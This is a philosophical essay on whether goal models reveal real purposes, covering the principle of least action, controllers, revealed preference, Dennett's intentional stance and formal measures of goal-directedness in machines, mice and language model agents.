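Interest in the principle of least action revived around 1900 because physicists found that it could unify mechanics, electrodynamics, thermodynamics and relativity. *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* quotes Max Planck's view that, of all the general laws of physics, it probably came closest to the ideal goal of theoretical research. Stöltzner (2002), in *The Principle of Least Action as the Logical Empiricist's Shibboleth*, connects this enthusiasm with Planck's realism, the view that successive theories converge on the truth. This view concerns laws and doesn't by itself require nature to have purposes.

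The logical empiricists, who wanted to rid science of metaphysics, did not embrace the principle. Historians disagree about why. Butterfield suggests in passing that its long association with teleology helps to explain why they rejected it so firmly. Stöltzner, who studied the question, describes silence more than rejection, and does not think teleology worried them. On his account, they confused Planck's metaphysics with the work of the mathematician David Hilbert, who used the principle to axiomatize physical theories, and they avoided both.

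Today most physicists treat the principle as a mathematical tool, equivalent to the ordinary equations of motion. Butterfield considers this equivalence a strong reason to reject final causes in this case. The equations and the starting positions and velocities determine the whole motion, so one can say that the starting state produces the path. He thinks this interpretation is "surely just as good" as the teleological one. But if the two are equally good, we can't use the equivalence to decide which is right. It shows only that one can accept the principle without believing in final causes.

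A better reason for preferring the causal reading is that the end points sometimes fail to determine a path. If the weight on the spring is pushed from its resting point, it returns there after half a swing, however hard the push. So if we know only that it left the resting point and returned half a swing later, infinitely many paths are possible, all with stationary action, whereas its starting position and velocity determine a single path.

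The ball also probably doesn't have a goal in any ordinary sense. If a gust pushes it sideways, it lands somewhere else rather than returning to its course toward the hand, and its path after the gust has stationary action for the new endpoint. A finalistic model can therefore evidently fit a system that isn't even goal-directed.

The principle of least action fits a system's motion partly because physicists chose the quantity to suit the motion. Stöltzner points out in *Can the principle of least action be considered a relativized a priori?* that Planck and Hilbert both knew the principle needs physical specification. Until someone specifies which quantity is stationary, the claim that *some* quantity is stationary excludes very little.

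### From a rule back to a goal

Engineers normally design a controller by starting with a goal and deriving a rule from it. Working backwards from a rule to a goal shows how freely the goal can be chosen.

A heating and cooling unit can be modelled causally, without a goal. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above 20, and u the change the unit makes over the next minute. If nothing else changes the room's temperature, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Suppose the unit follows the rule u = −0.5x, which halves x every minute. For a room that starts at 24 degrees, x is then 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on.

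In a finalistic model, each minute carries a penalty of 0.5x² for the error plus u² for the effort, and the actions are those that minimise the total penalty over all future minutes. Starting from x = 4, the rule gives penalties of 12, 3 and 0.75 in the first three minutes, and the total over all minutes is 16, which is x². To check that no other actions do better, we can suppose that the smallest possible total from any error x is x². Choosing u now then gives a total of 0.5x² + u² + (x + u)², where the last term covers all later minutes. This total is smallest at u = −0.5x, which is the rule, and there it equals x², as supposed.

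The unit therefore behaves exactly as if it were trading comfort against effort at a particular rate. But it also behaves as if the two costs were x² and 2u², or both multiplied by any other positive number, since multiplying every total by the same positive number doesn't change which is smallest. It also behaves as if it had the much more trivial goal of minimising (u + 0.5x)². This cost is zero when the unit follows its rule and positive when it doesn't, so following the rule is optimal. Anyone can write down a goal like this for any rule.

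The rule u = −1.5x overshoots, so a room that starts 4 degrees too warm is next 2 degrees too cold, then 1 too warm, then 0.5 too cold. The rule is stable and reduces the error as fast as the first rule, but it isn't optimal for any positive weights on x² and u². When the room is 4 degrees too warm, the unit cools it by 6 degrees, leaving it 2 degrees too cold. Cooling it by 2 degrees would leave it 2 degrees too warm. Squared errors are the same for warm and cold, so all later penalties would be the same, but the squared effort at this step would be 4 instead of 36.

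An observer who sees the overshoot can conclude that the unit isn't minimising any weighted sum of squared error and squared effort in which both weights are positive. But if effort is allowed to lower the cost, as in 4.5x² − u², then u = −1.5x has the lowest total cost of all the rules that eventually settle the room at 20 degrees. The table gives the total cost of each rule for a room that starts 4 degrees too warm.

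| Cost per minute | Total for u = −0.5x | Total for u = −1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5x² + u² | 16 | 58.7 |
| 4.5x² − u² | 90.7 | 48 |
| (u + 0.5x)² | 0 | 21.3 |
| (u + 1.5x)² | 21.3 | 0 |

A goal model excludes something only if somebody has restricted the goals it may use. The restriction may be perfectly sensible. Heating and cooling use energy, so an engineer has good grounds for insisting that effort is a cost. But those grounds come from knowing about heaters and electricity bills, and the record of x and u would never have supplied them. (Mesarovic's weaker kind of goal, which requires only a good enough result, would usually admit both rules.)

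In computer science, inferring the reward behind observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes it as famously underspecified, even though most methods assume the investigator knows how the surroundings respond to each action. If the investigator also has to guess the system's beliefs about its surroundings, many more answers are possible.

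### Shoppers and vending machines

Economists get from choices to goals in a similar way. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people choose, without assumptions about their minds, an approach that became known as revealed preference. Suppose someone takes tea when offered tea or coffee, coffee when offered coffee or water, and tea when offered tea or water. We can represent these choices by a utility function, which gives each drink a number so that the person always takes the drink with the higher one. Tea, coffee and water could get 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 2 and −7.

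If someone takes tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, the theory can't model their choices, because tea's number would have to be higher than coffee's, coffee's higher than water's, and water's higher than tea's. But this is again only because of a restriction, that each drink must keep the same number whatever the alternative is. If "water when the alternative is tea" counts as a different option from "water when the alternative is coffee", we can give 1 to whatever the person took from each pair and 0 to whatever they left, and the choices fit. This is the same trick as giving the controller the goal of following its own rule.

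There are stronger theorems for choices under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions, utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. These utilities are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero point, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

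Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether a utility function describes anything in the mind. On one view, it only summarizes choices. Saying that someone took tea because tea had the higher utility then doesn't explain the choice, since having the higher utility just means that they take tea. On the other view, it measures desires that exist before the choice and help cause it.

Mistakes provide a good argument for the second view. If a guest pours a drink from a pot of tea labelled "coffee", we can't tell which drink they wanted unless we know whether they believed the label. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman the general point that choices don't reveal preferences unless we know the person's beliefs, and behaviour doesn't reveal beliefs unless we know what the person values. A defender of the summary view could redescribe the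 option as "whatever is in that pot". The numbers would then fit the choice, but would no longer help predict what the guest will do after tasting the drink.

So economists who want to predict people probably need beliefs as well as preferences. But having a utility function is neither sufficient nor necessary for having desires. A vending machine that replaces a sold-out drink with the next one on its list chooses consistently, so it has a utility function, but few people would say that it wants to sell tea. A distracted person might choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No utility function fits those choices, but the person still wants something to drink.

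### A goal for every system

The controller and the shopper are special cases, but *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), prove that a very natural general theory doesn't separate systems with goals from the rest either.

At each step, a system in this framework receives one of finitely many sensor readings and produces one of finitely many actions, possibly at random. The theorist knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, so the evidence about its behaviour is as good as it could be. The framework represents the system by its probabilities for the next action and a rule for how those probabilities change after each step. This representation is already a causal model, so every system in the framework has a description without goals.

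To attribute a goal to a system, the theorist imagines an environment that takes in the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step, the environment may also produce a success signal, which the system never receives. The system's supposed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If no other behaviour would have a better chance in that environment, the theorist may treat the system as if it believed it was there and was trying to succeed. The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one, since the system could be wrong about where it is.

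Under these rules, every system has at least one interpretation as a goal-seeker. McGregor and colleagues define a "doom" environment in which every behaviour has zero chance of success, so every behaviour is optimal. A thermostat, a roulette wheel and a falling stone can therefore all be interpreted as ideally rational agents that believe, correctly within the interpretation, that they cannot succeed.

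An obvious response is to disallow ties by requiring surroundings in which the system's actual behaviour is the only best one, so that the goal and beliefs specify what the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that a goal and beliefs can uniquely specify a behaviour if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. The stricter requirement therefore excludes systems whose behaviour is partly random.

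McGregor and colleagues show that random behaviour is never the only best option, because it is always a mixture of other behaviours. Suppose a faulty thermostat turns its heater on with probability 0.3, whatever it senses. Its chance of success on that step is 0.3 times the chance it would have if it definitely turned the heater on, plus 0.7 times the chance it would have if it definitely left it off. A weighted average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged, so one of the two definite choices does at least as well.

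The other half of the proof uses a test built for each deterministic system. At every step, the imagined environment sends a random sensor reading and gives success with probability 3/4, as long as every action so far has matched what that system would do. After the first departure, the environment becomes the doom environment. A system that never departs eventually succeeds with probability 1. One that is sure to depart for the first time on the third step gets only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 63/64. Any other possible departure also lowers the probability.

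The test has to leave success uncertain and keep every sensor reading possible, and then it determines the system's whole behaviour. If success were certain on the first step, later actions would make no difference, and many behaviours would score equally well. If some sensor reading never came up, the system could react to it in any way without penalty.

A real thermostat with no random parts passes the test, because it is the unique ideal agent for an environment in which it can no longer reach its goal once it breaks its own rule. The same construction works for a clock. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes the result as in a sense a "no-go theorem". When all goals and beliefs are admissible, unique optimality requires only the absence of chance, so there is no other special feature of agents' behaviour for an observer to look for.

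Even that depends on comparing the system with every possible rival. Decision theorists have a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who can't remember whether they have already passed a junction. In a simple version, the driver succeeds only by going straight on at the first junction and turning at the second, and the two look identical. Always turning and never turning both fail. If the driver turns with probability p, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p is one half. Among drivers without memory, tossing a coin at each junction is therefore the single best policy. So the theorem about determinism doesn't mean that goals and chance are incompatible, because a random rule can be the best way to achieve a goal when memory is limited.

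In this framework, two interpretations of the same device can have almost nothing in common. A thermostat could be interpreted as trying to keep a room warm, or as trying to avoid a disaster that would follow any unusual click. The classical theorems about utility leave much less freedom, because two utility functions for the same person differ only by a fairly simple transformation.

### Demanding that beliefs stay consistent

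These interpretations attribute beliefs at a single moment, but a genuine believer should also revise its beliefs sensibly as new information comes in. McGregor and colleagues show that this requirement adds no obstacle when the system competes with all possible rivals, because if an interpretation fits the system now, a suitably updated version will fit after the next step.

The update is close to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, except that the system has to be treated as if it had learned that it hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. Suppose that, as far as the system can tell, there is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded and that action A would now bring a second success, and a 10 per cent chance that it hasn't and that only action B would bring the first. It should still choose B, because a second success is worth nothing.

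Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set a stricter test that uses the machine's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in which the decision-maker can't see the true state of the surroundings and has to work with probabilities. The test assumes that the theorist knows the machine's internal states and how they change. The theorist assigns a belief to each internal state, subject to two conditions. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new state's belief must follow from the old state's belief by Bayes' rule. The output in each state must also be the action that maximises expected reward over time, given that state's belief.

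One example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. When m is 0.5, an input of 1 moves it to 0.648, and an input of 2 moves it to 0.12. A theorist can read m as the machine's probability that some hidden condition holds. On this reading, the condition can change between steps, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.45. Input 1 then arrives with probability 0.9 if the condition holds and 0.4 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives (0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648, which matches the machine's new state. The machine's output switches from 1 to 2 at m = 0.1188, which is also where the best action switches in a decision problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978.

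This is much more impressive than the doom environment, because the whole pattern of internal changes has to match a calculation. It also distinguishes machines that behave alike but work differently inside. But the hidden condition may exist only in the mathematics, and the machine never receives the rewards. An agent's beliefs in this sense must be consistent with each other but may be entirely false.

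With that much freedom, a trivial interpretation passes this test too. Any machine with finitely many inputs and no randomness can be interpreted as being certain that the world contains a hidden copy of its own internal state, which changes whenever its own state does, and as being rewarded for whatever output it gives in that state. Its beliefs are then always up to date and its actions always optimal. The test does exclude some random machines. If a machine tosses an internal coin to decide its next output, the same input can lead to either of two internal states with different outputs. Bayes' rule allows only one new belief, so both states must represent that belief, which would then have to prescribe two different actions.

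The stricter test therefore constrains each interpretation more tightly, but every deterministic machine still has at least one. Biehl and Virgo use the word "agent" for a machine paired with a decision problem that it solves, so a machine that solves two problems gives two agents.

### What a trivial goal leaves open

If having a purpose meant only fitting some interpretation of this kind, the theorems would quickly settle the metaphysical question, and even a falling stone would have a purpose. Most people would reject the definition for that reason, which seems reasonable.

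The theorems also don't show that purposes are unreal. When a woman crosses the road to post a letter, her movements are optimal for the goal of making exactly those movements. This silly description doesn't count against the ordinary one, that her goal is to post the letter. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements of a ball's height, but the ball followed only one of them.

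The silly description is also a worse model than the ordinary one. We have to know a thermostat's rule before we can write down its test environment, so we learn nothing new from the resulting goal. We can state the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees without knowing the rule, and we can use it to predict something about what a different thermostat with the same setting would do. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* acknowledges that its framework has no way to rank interpretations by how natural or useful they are, and that the trivial ones will rarely if ever be worth using. It suggests that the limits on a real agent's memory and computing power may be part of the answer.

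The mathematics creates a difficulty for anyone who defines purpose by behaviour alone. If they allow every goal, everything will have one, so they have to restrict which goals count and justify the restriction by something other than behaviour. Someone who thinks purpose depends on a system's history, or on what it needs to survive, can accept all of these theorems, because a list of inputs and outputs includes neither. For the same reason, the separation thesis doesn't follow from interchangeable descriptions without the further premise that no other facts about the system could determine which description is correct.

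## If a goal model predicts better, is the system purposive?

The trivial goals that fit every system don't help to predict what any of them will do, so perhaps a system has a goal only if attributing that goal to it helps to predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this idea, starting with *Intentional Systems* (1971). If he is right, the methodological question and the metaphysical question have the same answer, and the separation thesis is false.

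### Three ways to predict

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup. A cook uses this stance to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. In the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, and then only the physical stance will help.

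Someone taking the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. They work out what the system ought to believe, given where it is and what it has had a chance to learn, and then what it ought to want, starting with basics such as food, comfort and survival. They expect it to do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. They can also attribute false beliefs and strange desires, but each needs a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion.

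The intentional stance produces a goal model, often a very powerful one. In Dennett's example, Mrs Gardner tells her husband on the telephone to pick up some wine on the way home, since he is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour. Anyone who overhears this can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A physicist with unlimited computing power could make the same prediction from the motions of particles, but would have to calculate everything that happened on the route, including the braking that prevented a crash at a junction five miles away.

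Dennett concludes from this success that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires. He acknowledges that this seems to count too many things as believers. For example, one could correctly predict that the lectern in a lecture hall will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

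Usefulness seems to depend on the user, though. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely gains nothing by attributing desires to it, and to sufficiently clever Martians, people might be as transparent as thermostats are to engineers. It would be odd if whether people had desires depended on who was observing them. Dennett replies that adopting the intentional stance is optional, but how well it would work is an objective matter. He also thinks the Martians would miss a real regularity if they predicted every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors but didn't see that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

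The Martians could calculate what each of those other movements would have done, but this is hardly an objection, because they would then have discovered the regularity themselves. Dennett's reply shows that the stance's success doesn't depend only on the observer's point of view. Whether the regularity amounts to a desire is harder to establish, and Dennett returned to the regularity's status ten years later.

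### When is a pattern real?

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with a printed picture of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a short sentence describes it completely. If nine of the dots are wrong, the sentence needs a list of exceptions, which adds about 90 bits because ten bits are enough to pick out each one. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of their positions would be longer than the picture, but an efficient code could still describe the exceptions in about 730 bits. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code will save anything on average, and the pattern is gone.

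On Dennett's definition, a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than dot by dot, whether or not anyone finds that description. Manolo Martínez and a co-author later derived a stricter criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule about how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a computer out of about ten trillion of these cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer could predict its behaviour by applying the rule to every cell through a few hundred thousand generations, or by working out White's best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly and stray cells may wreck the machine, but it takes far less computation.

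This is a convincing argument that such patterns are objective. But the stripes in the dots are also objective, and they have no purpose. So a realist about purpose can accept the definition and still ask why fitting a pattern that is most briefly described by mentioning a goal should be the same as having a goal. Dennett answers that beliefs and desires are like centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point, not a part of the object, but physicists have good reason to talk about it, and it would be strange to look for the *real* centre of gravity behind the calculations.

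Two people, Brown and Jones, might each have a scheme for interpreting a woman called Ella that predicts her well over the years. The schemes disagree about some important decisions, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and neither can be improved by studying its failures. Dennett accepts the uncomfortable consequence that there need be no deeper fact about which beliefs and desires Ella really has. A stronger realist would insist that there is such a fact and that one or both interpreters have missed it. Dennett is therefore only a mild realist about purpose. He thinks purposes are as real as the patterns, and that when two patterns are equally good, there is no answer to which purpose is the real one.

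### The stone, the thermostat and the Go program

A thrown stone is the easiest system to judge by this standard. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that someone who supposes the stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. Using Newton's laws is simpler. The goal of making its action stationary does yield the parabola, but it predicts nothing that Newton's laws don't.

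"Heat if it is colder than 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of the thermostat, so if having a purpose depends on the goal model's advantage, it is unclear whether the thermostat has one. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to decide. An animal looks for food in many different ways and in response to many different signals, and no single chemical or physiological explanation is likely to cover just those cases. They share the goal of getting food. In an ordinary thermostat, one mechanism already covers every click of the switch, so the goal isn't needed to group them together.

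Dennett prefers to treat the thermostat as a minimal case of a system with beliefs. One might grant it half a dozen, such as that the boiler is on, but the same control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. If it were given an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer, each addition would make it harder to put the device to any other use or to interpret its internal states in any other way. Dennett sees no point in this process at which a real believer suddenly appears. This helps with the torpedo that follows a decoy as readily as a ship. Because the torpedo has only one sense, the noise is as good a candidate for its goal as the ship. If it also checked for a hull and a wake, fewer interpretations of its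 goal would fit.

A Go-playing program is at the other end of the scale. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

But a short description isn't always easy to use. Someone who knows only that the network's goal is to win can't predict where it will put its next stone unless they play about as well as it does. They can still usually rule out most of the legal moves, and they can predict with confidence that a much weaker opponent will lose. The goal model predicts the outcome well and the moves only moderately well, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that specifies only a goal.

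### The player that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic list. It behaves exactly like an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own. A similar machine could play chess from a table that lists the move a good program would make in every position. Using the intentional stance, we can predict the table's moves exactly as well as the program's. So if wanting to win only requires being predictable in this way, the table also wants to win.

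Dennett doesn't discuss such a table in *True Believers*, but his argument there suggests a reply. As a system must handle more inputs and produce more kinds of behaviour, the number of combinations grows very rapidly. A brain is finite, compact and fast, so it must have an efficient way to generate responses. The chess table would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries, and a table for an ordinary human day would be unimaginably larger. In practice, then, anything that passes as a good chess player or conversationalist isn't looking everything up, and we can infer something about how it works inside from its behaviour.

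For small enough systems, however, the table is practical. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a booklet could list a good move for each. A child who follows the booklet will never lose, and neither will a program that searches ahead to the end of the game. The program compares moves by what they lead to, but the booklet contains no such comparison. The two behave identically, so by Dennett's standard there is equal reason to say that each wants to avoid defeat.

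A defender could accept this and add that the booklet really does contain the pattern, since the shortest description of its thousands of entries is that each is a move that doesn't lose. That seems true, but the booklet has the pattern because whoever compiled it worked out the moves, and it is natural to say that the purpose was the compiler's. Someone who says this is relying on facts about history or internal organisation, and no longer treats prediction as the only test of purpose.

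*True Believers* makes predictability the definition of having beliefs and desires, and the lookup table is an objection to that definition. A weaker claim survives it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems, and perhaps the impossibility of explaining them without it, is at least good evidence that they really are agents. Evidence can mislead in unusual cases and still be good evidence. But if prediction is only evidence, it has to be evidence of something else, and one needs an account of what that is. (John Searle, for one, held that talk of a thermostat's beliefs is never more than a metaphor.)

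### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a system and calculates how probable its moves would be if it were a "device", which reacts to its inputs by a rule, and if it were an "agent", which optimises something. The two hypotheses start with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability that the system is an agent is the probability of its moves under the agent model, divided by the sum of their probabilities under both models.

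In their experiment, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device model assumes that each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, so the model covers about 10¹⁴ rules that assign one move to each situation, along with unreliable versions of those rules. When a situation first comes up, the model gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle then makes the same move every time in that situation, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

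The agent model assumes that the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons and usually steps along a shortest path to it. It averages over the four goals and over every degree of reliability from perfect to useless. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability each model assigned to several runs, so a lower figure means better prediction.

| Run | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
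| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if the agent may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| The same run, if it may not | 64.49 | 92.14 |

In the run to the magenta balloon, the figures differ by 6.85, which makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". For the circles, "device" is more than 200 million times as probable as "agent". The method has no third option, so it classes the random run as a device with probability 0.92, even though no rule describes that run well.

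The last two rows show how much the verdict depends on the observer. The moves are the same in both, but it changes from overwhelmingly "agent" to overwhelmingly "device" when the observer's agent model no longer allows a change of mind. Preferring the first agent model because people do change their minds relies on knowledge about agents that the observer had before seeing the grid.

The device model also depends on background knowledge. Suppose a puck slides ten cells down a long empty corridor towards a balloon. The device model gives this a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 and so on, or 1/286. The agent model gives it at least 1/44, because a perfectly reliable walker heading for that balloon would move the same way. The method therefore favours "agent" by at least 6.5 to one, although the puck is only sliding. An observer who knew about pucks, and gave half the weight among devices to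 "keeps going straight", would reach the opposite verdict.

Letting the device model include every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones, would avoid hand-picked rules but make agents hard to distinguish from devices. Some of those programs plan towards goals, so describing an agent as a device would never take more than a fixed amount of extra code. To keep the distinction, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which makes the distinction depend partly on how much computation is available to the observer. They describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and knowledge.

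### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly a system pursues a goal, instead of classifying it as goal-directed or not. Under its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming the system is optimising that function.

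To calculate it, one takes each average utility the system could achieve, from worst to best, and finds the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. One then picks the behaviour that best predicts what the system actually does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this behaviour gives to the system's choices, minus the same figure for blind guessing.

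In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability p, the best predictor in the set also uses p, and the score is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, one that finds it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that finds it half the time scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable from the same utility function, though one could put a minus sign on the score in such cases.

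The score has some sensible properties. It doesn't change when all the utilities are doubled, and it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. In another grid, the score for the best behaviour fell as MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

An ordinary thermostat can score 0.69 on this measure, the same as the perfect mouse. It gets this score if the room is below 20 degrees half the time and above it otherwise, and the thermostat always takes the setting that brings the room closer to 20. A lookup table that makes the same choices gets the same score, because the formula depends only on the choices. A real mouse can score higher in other situations, because the maximum rises with the number of decisions and options. The higher score reflects how much evidence the situation can provide, and it doesn't identify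 anything the mouse has and the thermostat lacks.

The modeller must also choose which outcomes to examine. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every system without randomness gets the maximum score if the "outcome" is its own sequence of actions. This restates the theorem that every such system has a trivial goal. They avoid the problem by examining effects on the surroundings instead, which is reasonable but is still the modeller's choice. They conclude that the score measures how much evidence a set of variables provides of goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variables.

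### Does the score belong to the system?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such measures aren't objective. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

Some of their examples are variations on the mouse. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering. In another, the mouse is replaced by a stone that craves cheese but can't move. In a third, the cheese is replaced by a black hole, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. In each case, as in the doom environment, every behaviour counts as optimal, including random behaviour.

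These cases are not a serious problem for the 2024 measure. If every choice leads to the same utility, only one average utility is possible, and the most random way to achieve it is to choose uniformly at random. The best predictor therefore does no better than guessing, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the case of the stone, but they observe that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get. They are right, but that is the correct result if the score measures evidence, because even if a mouse wants cheese, its movements in a room without any can't show it.

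Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice shows a practical difficulty. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, one may walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. But many objective quantities are hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

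Their most persuasive argument is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. If there is only one piece of cheese, which is yellow and filling, all these goals predict the same movements. Testing the mouse in new situations, for instance with yellow plastic, can distinguish some of them. But the list of possible goals has no obvious end, and the modeller decides which distinctions to test.

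*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives an exact limit on how much an observer can learn about a system's goal by watching it. It divides the observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal into uncertainty about which way of behaving the system follows and uncertainty between goals that lead to the same way of behaving. Suppose four goals are equally likely, which is two bits of uncertainty, and they form two pairs whose members would produce identical behaviour in every situation that can arise. Watching can reveal which pair contains the goal, which removes one bit, but the other bit remains however long the observer watches.

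The best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard is that a fit between a model and a system can still be a fact about the system. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both, but nobody can make it fit by deciding that it does. Similarly, once someone has specified the cheese, the choices and the situations, the mouse's score is 0.19 whatever anyone wants, and a mouse that ignores cheese can't get that score. Dennett draws the same distinction when he says that we choose a stance freely but that its success is a matter of objective fact.

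The reply shows only that the mouse really is predictable in terms of cheese, which Rajcic and Søgaard needn't deny. They deny that the number reveals a goal that exists inside the mouse before anyone chooses a model, and the reply gives no reason to think that it does.

### Looking inside as well

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that directly grades AI systems on purpose and other aspects of intentional behaviour. A system gets a low grade for purpose if it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and a higher one if it keeps to the goal despite distractions. These grades measure persistence, which a good thermostat also has. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats precise, measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done.

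*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an examination of its internal states. The model had to reach a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells, one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, perhaps because keys are usually useful in games.

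A wrong move can come from a mistaken belief as well as from a weak goal, as when a dog digs for a bone that is no longer there. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the wrong moves came from mistakes about the layout.

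Overall, about 87 per cent of moves were right on the real grid and only 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed one, so the supposed beliefs predicted the model's behaviour less well than the facts did. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced a blurred map to single locations. Simple changes to the model's internal activity also did not reliably change its moves. The model may therefore contain the map without using it to choose moves.

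Rajcic and Søgaard had less success in looking for goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals aren't directly encoded, because networks can realise the same goal in so many ways. The result is a reason for caution, but it only weakly supports their conclusion, since a classifier can miss information that is there, and a network's activity during a task may be easier to interpret than its weights.

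### Do organisms minimise free energy?

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, applies a goal model to living things in general. According to the principle, organisms act and perceive as if they were minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy.

Suppose a lizard has a model on which it is in a warm place with probability 0.9. Its skin gives the correct reading, "warm" or "cold", nine times out of ten. The surprise of a reading is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. A "cold" reading has probability 0.18 and a surprise of 1.71, while a "warm" reading has probability 0.82 and a surprise of 0.20. Free energy is the surprise plus a penalty for holding beliefs that differ from what Bayes' rule would give:

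F = KL[q(s), p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the reading, s is the true state of the surroundings, q is the lizard's current belief about s, and KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

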